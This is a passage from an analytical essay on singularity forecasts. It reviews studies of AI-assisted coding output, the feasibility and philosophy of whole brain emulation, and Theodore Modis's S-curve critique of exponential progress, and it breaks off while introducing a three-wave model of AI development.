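Lanier's argument is stronger for ordinary software, even when AI systems help write it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete code as a person types, agents that work alongside the person and agents that work alone.

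| Stage of work | Activity after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The headline increase of 180 percent in coding activity refers to commits, and the 30 percent increase refers to releases. The researchers explain the decline by bottlenecks in work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate that AI output can replace this work only poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows how strong the effect can be. If X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on the later stages, output is

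Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H and the amount of code both start at 1 and H stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. Counting releases also does not measure any increase in what each release contains, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

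*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double their output with AI within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes common to the whole company, their main estimate was a 46 percent gain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The typical pull request became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, but nobody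 measured how useful the added code was.

The same study offers indirect evidence on Lanier's claim about old code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer collections also used more modern programming technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

An earlier study found an even larger gap between AI's share of the code and its effect on output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Their estimate dates from mid-2025, before the most capable coding agents.

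Much of the bottleneck in these studies is human attention, which is not an intrinsic limit of software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If that holds, companies could remove part of the bottleneck by automating more of the later stages. But many defects do not lead to a reversal, including the gradual build-up of hard-to-maintain code, which was Lanier's main complaint.

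## Whether the trends lead to mind uploading

Mind uploading would get around Lanier's objection. If engineers could copy the functional organisation of a particular brain into a computer, they would have the software of intelligence without having to write it, and the person's mind might go on running there. Moravec described such a transfer in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Kurzweil saw it as one route to near-immortality.

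Neuroscientists call the technical goal whole brain emulation. In their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

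### Five steps

Uploading takes five steps, and failure at any of them would prevent it. Kurzweil and Moravec had a long record of measurements for only one step, running the model.

| Step | What Kurzweil and Moravec relied on |
|---|---|
| Preserve the brain and scan it finely enough to show its synapses, the connections between neurons | Kurzweil charted the improving resolution of scanners, but assumed that microscopic robots in the blood vessels would supply the finest detail. Moravec assumed a robot surgeon. |
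| Turn the scan into a wiring map | Assumption |
| Infer how each neuron and synapse behaves | Assumption, though Kurzweil took encouragement from models of a few brain regions |
| Run the model | Extrapolation of computing power |
| Check that it behaves like the original | Assumption. Moravec imagined a patient who stays awake and presses a button to compare the copy with his own tissue. |

Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar distinction based on what drives each technology. Games, business and science create demand for faster computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, so a forecaster can extend that trend for as long as its causes last. Few people have a reason to pay for machines that handle large amounts of brain tissue or software that infers a synapse's function from its image, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought these parts of the work were the hardest to forecast. Zanichelli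 and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Preservation has gone further than most of the other work. Nectome, an American company, fixes brain tissue chemically and then stores it at low temperature. According to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, a 2015 study showed that the technique preserves the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains. The technique does not keep the brain working, so it could save a mind only if the preserved structure holds everything that matters to the mind.

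### How much detail a copy needs

A program that imitates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in the original's circuits, because only the bits affect the result. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, since nobody can predict the large eddies without modelling the small ones. Brain emulation is feasible only if brains have scale separation at some practical level, and nobody knows whether they do.

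The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. To date each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part needs and the number of time steps per second. Level 5 divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, which gives

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ steps per second = 10²² operations per second

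They then extended two trends, a slow one for ordinary computers and a fast one for supercomputers. The last column updates the result, starting from the 5.2 × 10¹³ operations per second that $1,000 spent on a graphics card bought in 2023, on the assumption that this figure doubles every 16 months or every 2.1 years.

| Level and what the model includes | Operations per second | Ordinary computers, $1 million (2008 forecast) | Supercomputers (2008 forecast) | $1 million of graphics cards, from 2023 prices |
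|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: each neuron's firing and its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2029–2032 |
| 5: also voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2046–2060 |
| 6: also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2060–2081 |
| 8: also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 | 2069–2095 |
| 10: every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 2139–2206 |

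(Sandberg and Bostrom label the supercomputer column "$1 million" too, but its dates start from the speed of a 2008 machine that they price at about $100 million. For $1 million, each date should be about seven years later.)

Computing has since improved at a rate between the roadmap's two trends, so this part of it has held up well. The choice of level matters far more, and only research on the brain can show which level is right. Moving from level 4 to level 6, both of which the participants considered reasonable, delays the date by 25 years on the fast trend and 45 years on the slow one.

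Moravec's success in forecasting hardware may not extend to mind uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom place his estimate of the brain's computing power at level 3, which treats neurons in groups, and Kurzweil's at level 4. The neuroscientist John Fiala told the workshop that capturing what is specific to one person's brain probably requires at least level 4. Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second might therefore be enough for a machine as intelligent as a person but not for a copy of a particular person.

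### What researchers have mapped and run

The first complete wiring map of a nervous system, covering the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. In October 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse looked at images, so they could compare wiring with activity in the same animal.

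On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons, more than any other. The largest mapped sample of human brain is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

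Recording a living brain is harder than mapping a dead one. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons at once and about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual pulses. In mice, they have recorded about a million neurons, or one percent of the brain's total. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future.

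Running the model is the easiest step at small scales. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a way to run the male fly's network on a single programmable chip. For larger brains, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would require up to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest current graphics chips. Companies already own larger machines than this.

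The Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons suggests how little such a machine can do without a map of the brain's wiring. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed. According to Asimov Press, the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show single cells. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of data more fundamental than any hardware limit.

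### What would close the gap by 2045

The human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly brain mapped in 2024, or a little over 19 doublings. At $100 per neuron, the approximate cost in recent zebrafish projects, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The table compares past progress with the progress needed to map a complete human brain by 2045. In the second row, the target price is $1 billion.

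| Measure | Past pace | Pace needed | Date at the past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the largest complete map: 302 in 1986, 139,255 in 2024 | Doubling every 4.3 years | Doubling every 13 months | About 2107 |
| Cost per neuron: $16,500 in 1986, about $100 in 2025 | Halving every 5.3 years | Halving every 18 months | About 2094 |

Each past rate is an average calculated from only two data points, which is a weak basis for a forecast, and there are signs that costs are now falling much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human checking. Asimov Press now describes a way to produce the same map in about five years for $100 million. Most of the saving would come from reducing human checking, because AI traces neurons with fewer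 errors and coloured protein labels help to tell neighbouring cells apart.

If someone completes the mouse map for $100 million by 2031, a human map by 2045 will look more likely. A human map would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data, so it would cost $200–280 billion at the same cost per unit of data. To reach $1 billion by 2045, the cost would have to halve every 21 or 22 months, close to the pace at which computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil saw this kind of sudden speed-up in the genome project. But the $100 million figure is an estimate by a supporter of the field, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

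Speed is a further constraint. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take two million years of continuous work. For a thousand systems to finish one brain between 2035 and 2045, each would have to be about 200 times as fast as today's. Speed would have to double roughly every 16 months until 2035 to reach that level.

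### Whether a wiring map reveals function

The science journalist John Horgan argued in 2008 that uploading would fail because of the neural code, the rules that turn electrical pulses in the brain into perceptions, memories and decisions. An article on BrainHQ (2004) compares the code to the brain's software. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, which introduces the special issue on the singularity that included Horgan's essay, agrees with him that enthusiasts underestimate how intricate the brain is. Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, adds that each mind may be so individual that extracting it would be extremely difficult.

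In *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness*, however, Horgan asked the neuroscientist whether scientists would ever crack the neural code, and Koch replied "Of course". He noted that they can already make a good guess at what kind of video a person is watching from blood flow in the visual brain. That is a long way from reading a memory, and Koch gave no date for cracking the code.

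Sandberg and Bostrom reply, more convincingly, that an emulation may not require anyone to understand the brain's code. Engineers would need a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Copying these would reproduce any higher-level code too, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language she cannot read. The reply also answers the worry about individuality, since each copy would start from one individual's brain. But engineers who can't read the code would not notice when a copying mistake does serious damage, and they would still have to know which physical details of the brain to copy.

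Nobody yet knows which features of a brain an upload would have to copy. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a connection acts. Researchers have had the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that a simulation of its whole nervous system has only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a few behaviours. This is strong evidence against any forecast that treats mapping the wiring as the hard part.

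Research on the fruit fly, however, shows that wiring can reveal a good deal about some circuits. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley built a model from the fly's wiring and simple rules for how its neurons fire. When they simulated sugar activating the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the feeding circuits in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Zanichelli and colleagues want to measure wiring, molecules and activity in the same small animals, learn how structure predicts function, and apply the result to brains too large to record. It is not yet known whether rules learned from a fly or a fish will hold for a human cortex. Uploading a person would depend on the answer, because the scan destroys the brain whose activity it is supposed to explain.

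A dispute in March 2026 showed how hard it is to check a model. The American company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Futurism reported that the model had 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists objected that Eon had joined existing models of a fly's brain and body, and asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord between them.

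*The digital sphinx* illustrated the objection by attaching a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and training the combination by trial and error until it, too, moved like a fly. Since no worm brain has controlled a fly, lifelike movement after training is very weak evidence that the brain model is correct. The same caution applies to a September 2026 project in which hobbyists connected the male fly map to the video game DOOM. According to IlSoftware.it, the developers themselves decided which neurons would move the player and fire the gun.

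A better test would look for something that only the original animal had learned. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers its training. Success would show that a scan can capture an individual memory, which no result has shown so far.

Researchers in the field remain fairly confident that human brains will be emulated. Asimov Press expects the first human emulation within "the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that only the timing is uncertain. These judgements are informed, but they come from people who have chosen to work on the problem, and they rest more on progress in mapping brains than on an understanding of how brains function.

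### Whether the copy would be conscious, and whether it would be you

An emulation that passed every test might still lack a mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could reproduce a person's behaviour without understanding or experiencing anything. Chalmers replies that a machine that also reproduced the brain's internal computational structure would have the same mental life. He imagines replacing the brain's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do the same job. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish with a single small replacement or fade while the person kept sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible. Someone who believes consciousness requires living tissue can still accept that it would fade, because the person's behaviour would never reveal it.

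Whether a person would survive uploading is a separate question, since a conscious copy could be a new person. Present methods of mapping synapses slice the brain, so an upload made with them would destroy the original. If a scan instead left the original person unharmed, most people would say that he was still in his own body and that the computer held someone else. Chalmers sets out the pessimistic argument that if the copy is someone else while the original lives, killing the original can hardly turn the copy into him. Kurzweil raised the same difficulty in a 2001 essay, in which he imagined being told that his copy was running and that his old brain was no longer needed.

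Gradual uploading suggests that a person could survive the process. If surgeons replaced one percent of a patient's brain each month, he would presumably survive every operation, and after a hundred months his brain would be entirely artificial and he would still be himself. Chalmers considers this the safer way to upload. A sceptic can reply that many small changes sometimes add up to a large one, just as removing one grain of sand at a time eventually leaves no heap. Anyone who believes that people would survive gradual uploading but not sudden uploading has to explain why the speed makes the difference.

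Other critics hold that minds depend on bodies. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises an essay on uploading in which Victoria Lorrimar stresses the importance of this idea and encourages theologians to reflect on it. Experiments can test part of this objection. If hormones or signals from the gut shape thought, engineers can add them to the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a convincing body and surroundings would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. No improvement in the model would answer the rest of the objection, which holds that a mind is something a living organism does and that a simulated organism is not alive.

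No trend in computing can settle these disputes, because both sides predict the same measurements. A believer in uploading expects the copy to remember its childhood and insist that it is conscious. A sceptic expects the same, because the copy would have the structure that made the original say such things. Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro* notes that a copy could wake up convinced that it was the person who had died, and this conviction would not be evidence that the dead person had woken too. Cheaper computing would let people run the experiment sooner, but it would not make the result easier to interpret.

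### The charge that uploading is religion

Glenn Zorpette, who introduced the special issue of IEEE Spectrum, thought uploading appealed to people mainly because they feared death. People have always longed to escape it, he wrote, and believers in the singularity predict fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that they can hope to live forever. Scientific American quotes a stronger complaint Horgan made in 2009, that the last thing humanity needed was "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

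Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in more detail. He traced the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books to Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. In both sets of texts, Geraci and Robinson explain, the world is divided into a better part and a worse one, such as mind and body or software and hardware. People feel trapped in the worse part, where they learn slowly and die, and they expect to enter a glorious new world in transformed bodies. The order of events also matches. In Revelation, Christ rules on Earth for a thousand years before the final transformation, and Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to create an earthly paradise before minds leave biological bodies.

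The resemblance is real, but it does not show that the forecast is false. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and the wish had no effect on whether wings could work. Zorpette himself accepted that the brain is a kind of computer and expected science to explain consciousness eventually. He disputed the timetable and the hope that people now alive would benefit, and evidence about brain scanning and mapping can test both.

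Forecasters' motives matter more when there is little evidence. They can't distort the measured price of computing much, but they have to use judgement about when researchers will learn to infer function from structure, and those who hope to be uploaded may be optimistic. That is a reason to check whether forecasters tend to predict dates within their own lifetimes. Critics have leanings too. The journalist who quoted Horgan admitted that years of science writing had made him strongly resistant to hype, and that the singularity seemed made to bring out the worst in people like him.

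To guard against wishful thinking, Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo that people who propose an untested technology should list their assumptions and describe experiments that could prove them wrong. Their roadmap follows this rule. For example, its programme would fail if brains turned out to have no scale separation. A believer in Revelation offers no comparable test. By this standard, the scientific part of uploading is an ordinary but very uncertain research programme, while the promise that a particular person will wake up in the machine is, for now, a matter of faith or philosophy.

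## Whether progress follows an exponential or an S-curve

Most forecasts of a singularity, like forecasts of mind uploading, assume that present trends will continue for decades. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, thinks they won't. In his view, every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which eventually levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off, but he and Modis disagree about when the slowdown will come and whether a new technology will then take over.

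### Why early data fit both curves

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table shows how it grows with no ceiling, with a ceiling of 1,000 and with a ceiling of a million.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

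In year 5, someone whose measurements were off by 5 percent could not tell the three curves apart. By year 10, the pure exponential is twice as high as the curve with the lower ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a LessWrong post, points out that the ceiling hardly affects early growth, so early measurements contain very little information about it. The post recommends asking what limits the growth instead of looking for the best-fitting S-curve.

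Errors in real data can be much larger than 5 percent. Modis (2007) returned to American AIDS figures ten years after fitting a curve to them and found that some had been revised by up to 80 percent.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the two curves differ by 15 percent, which he considered enough to distinguish them easily, once the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. In the example above, this happens shortly after year 7. He also argued that a trend with a serious effect on society has usually reached at least 7 percent of its ceiling, so it can grow no more than about fourteenfold.

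Later data have not fit his ceilings well. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold from its level around 2012. Nvidia's largest graphics chips, a different type, went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold increase, so the exponential was also far off. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. About nine in ten people in both places now use it. His best example was American oil, whose cumulative production had followed an S-curve closely. On such a curve, yearly output keeps falling after the midpoint, but companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 yearly output passed its 1970 record.

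A forecaster who draws an S-curve has to guess its ceiling, and a bad guess can mislead as much as ignoring the ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), reviews 25 studies that extrapolated technological trends. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and that forecasters have no generally accepted best method.

### Twenty-eight milestones

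Modis (2002) had already compared the two curves on a much larger scale in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which tried to measure how fast complexity has grown since the Big Bang. He collected 302 dates from 13 lists of major events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis grouped the dates into 28 milestones, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

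Scientists have no agreed way to measure complexity, so Modis inferred it from the spacing of the milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

Here ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone i adds, I is the importance they all share and ΔTᵢ is the time until the next milestone. Setting I to 1 gives these values for the latest milestones:

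| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24: printing press, discovery of the New World, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 0.003 |
| 25: industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.008 |
| 26: modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 27: structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 28: internet, human genome | 5 | Unknown in 2002 | Unknown in 2002 |

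Modis fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve to the 27 known values, using each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. In a standard test of fit, the S-curve scored 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent. The score is the chance that random errors alone would produce a mismatch at least as large, so the test ruled out neither curve.

The exponential and the S-curve differ clearly only at the last known point. With the constants Modis published, the interval between milestones 27 and 28 is 29 years on the exponential and 42 on the S-curve, compared with 45 by his dates. Apart from his own list, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought the calendar format had distorted Sagan's dates. His preference for the S-curve therefore depends heavily on one interval, and the dates for that interval are largely his own.

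### The dates he published

The two fits led to very different forecasts, which makes Modis's work unusually easy to check.

| Fit | Dates of the next five milestones |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| S-curve | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 |

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) updated his 2002 study and reported that none of the five milestones forecast from an exponential trend had occurred.

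The missing milestones are good evidence against Modis's exponential, but that curve is more extreme than the word "exponential" suggests. Because Modis plotted complexity against the milestone's number, each interval on his curve is less than half as long as the one before. These intervals have a finite sum, so the formula puts infinitely many milestones before the end of 2022. In calendar time, the curve therefore has a finite-time singularity, unlike Kurzweil's double exponential. The missing milestones don't rule out progress that accelerates more slowly.

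Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That was 14 years after the exponential's date for the next milestone and ten years before the S-curve's. Neither forecast was close, but the S-curve did better because the exponential also predicted four more milestones by 2021.

He then fitted a new S-curve to 14 milestones in human history, from the control of fire to AI, and predicted the next one for 2050–2052. In 2002 he had placed the fastest growth in complexity around 1990. On the new curve, growth is fastest at the midpoint, about 2015, almost three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. In both studies, the fastest growth came close to when he was writing.

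Modis (2026) calls the method in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* approximate and heuristic. The last five intervals between the paper's milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the milestones are still getting closer together. The slowdown appears only in the forecast, and a new milestone in the 2030s would move the peak again.

Modis also defends the S-curve with an analogy from physics. Cream resting on coffee and cream fully mixed into it are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complicated. He expects human society to pass through a similar peak of complexity. The analogy makes an eventual decline easier to imagine, but it gives no reason to put the peak in this century. In 2002 he drew the corollary that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, whereas astronomers expect the smallest stars to shine for trillions of years.

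### Who decides what counts

In his 2022 update, Modis wrote that the previous 25 years had brought many small milestones but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Someone who thinks progress is exponential could point to the smartphone in 2007, deep learning and gene editing in 2012, and mRNA vaccines in 2020. These dates loosely match the exponential forecast, much as 2023 matches 2033. Neither match is a proper test, because the people choosing the milestones know which dates would fit the forecast.

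Whether deep learning and gene editing qualify as milestones depends partly on how one dates an invention. Modis uses the time when society began to feel its effects, so he dates AI to 2023, when chatbots had become popular, and not to the breakthroughs in deep learning around 2012. But he dates the structure of DNA to about 1950, decades before genetic engineering affected many people. The CRISPR method of gene editing might be a milestone of its own if dated by its discovery in 2012, but it may be too early to judge it by its effects, since regulators approved the first treatment based on it only in late 2023.

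Modis tried to reduce his own influence on the list of milestones by writing to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. A few eminent scientists looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions. Of the four full lists behind the 2025 study, he compiled one with a colleague and checked and edited another that ChatGPT had generated. A better test would be to have historians who had not seen the forecasts choose and date the milestones by a rule fixed in advance.

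### Whether recent events only seem closer together

Even honest and independent list-makers may share a bias, because people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. Modis raised this objection to his own list in 2012. When someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. If events seem less important the longer ago they happened, a list made in any century will show acceleration towards its own time, even when important events have occurred at a steady rate.

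Such a bias would produce the spacing seen in his 28 milestones. The origin of life is dated about 4 billion years before 2000, and the milestone that includes DNA and the transistor, 24 steps later, is dated 50 years before 2000. On average, each milestone is therefore 2.1 times as old as the next. People would choose events in this pattern if they remembered about as many from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 10 to 100 years ago.

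The way Modis grouped the dates may have added to the effect. He sorted the 302 dates into periods that grow longer by a constant factor towards the past, each chosen to contain one cluster. Taking one milestone from each such period produces intervals that shrink towards the present. He says the clusters were already visible in the data, but a different grouping could have produced a different number of milestones.

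Modis replies that people do not forget the most important events. He adds that his forecast depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for much forgetting. This defends the forecast better than it defends the claim that a single law has operated since the Big Bang. It does not fully defend the forecast either, because the list of 28 milestones combines into one the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method, which developed over roughly two centuries, but gives the twentieth century three.

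In his postscript on Kurzweil, Lanier showed how easily a choice of points can create a trend. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was dying out. An optimist in the 1960s could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement, and predicted a moral singularity for about 1969. Lanier also gave an example of a real trend that had a limit. Dinosaurs grew larger in an evolutionary arms race, but extrapolating their growth would eventually have predicted dinosaurs tall enough to touch the moon.

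In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen events to fit his curve by plotting 15 lists from different sources, which all show events crowding together towards the present. Their agreement is good evidence against the charge, but it cannot remove a bias that all the list-makers share. The lists also add less to Modis's evidence than they seem to, because, according to Modis, Kurzweil used the data behind the 28 milestones.

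The same data led Kurzweil to expect further acceleration and Modis to expect a slowdown. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the data fit either the first half of an S-curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity. Even complete agreement about the past would not settle the dispute, because the two curves differ mainly in the future.

### Innovations per head

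Instead of selecting a few events, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, took 7,200 innovations from a recent history of science and technology and compared their frequency with the size of the world's population (Arthur, *Entering a dark age of innovation*, 2005). He concluded that innovation peaked in 1873 and then declined (Huebner, *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, 2005). He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

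He also examined American patents per head. Reason (2005) reports that they peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999.

Total innovation can rise while innovation per head falls. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so if innovation per head had halved in that time, the total would still have more than doubled. The total matters more for a singularity, because everyone can use an invention once it exists. Innovation per head still matters, because if it keeps falling after the population stops growing, the total will fall too.

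John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change, objected that Huebner had missed much of modern innovation. Smart argued in a review that innovations may get harder to notice without becoming fewer, according to a commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). A modern car, for example, contains many software and manufacturing improvements that no general history would list. This is a plausible reason to distrust the decline Huebner reported, but it doesn't show that innovation is accelerating, because nobody has counted the hidden improvements. People overcount recent inventions when they rely on memory, but historians need time to recognise which ones matter, so a history book may undercount them.

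The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures that Charles Murray compiled for another purpose in his book *Human Accomplishment*. This supports Huebner, but Murray's survey ends in 1950, so it provides no evidence about the decades since then.

Huebner expected innovation per head to fall to medieval levels by 2024, according to *The declining rate of technological innovation* (Dienekes, 2005). His forecast has done poorly on patents per head, the easiest measure to update. Americans received about 0.5 patents per thousand people in 2019, compared with about 0.4 in 1915. Changes in patent law make such comparisons unreliable, and a patent may protect a trivial idea. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* describes a way to identify important patents by comparing their texts and looking for those that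 differ from earlier work but resemble later work. This avoids relying on anyone's list of great inventions, but nobody can judge the newest patents this way until later ones exist.

### How S-curves could form an exponential

Kurzweil's main answer to Modis is that the limits of one technology do not apply to the next, as his five generations of computing hardware suggest.

Successive S-curves form an exponential only if new technologies keep multiplying performance at a steady rate. If each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and takes over ten years later, performance grows tenfold a decade on average for as long as new technologies keep appearing. Even if every technology has a successor, growth slows when the ceilings rise by smaller factors each time, such as tenfold, then fivefold, then twofold, or when each transition takes longer than the one before. Modis expects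 a slowdown like this because he thinks that small S-curves always lie within a larger one that also levels off.

To support Kurzweil, the record would have to include many transitions from one technology to the next, without the gains shrinking or the waits growing longer. Computing has had only four, and most of its growth since 1960 came from integrated circuits. The evidence would be more convincing if forecasters named the next technology and its ceiling before it took over, since anyone can divide past progress into S-curves afterwards. Even if progress has been exponential across many technologies, it might be in the early part of a larger S-curve, and forecasters could not estimate that curve's ceiling from early data any better than they can for a single technology.

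### Three waves of AI

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI. They fitted a sum of three S-curves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, to the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started another. They therefore do not expect a singularity in the foreseeable future.

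They compared their model with several other curves. The AIC in the table is a score that penalises a model for extra adjustable constants, and a lower score is better.

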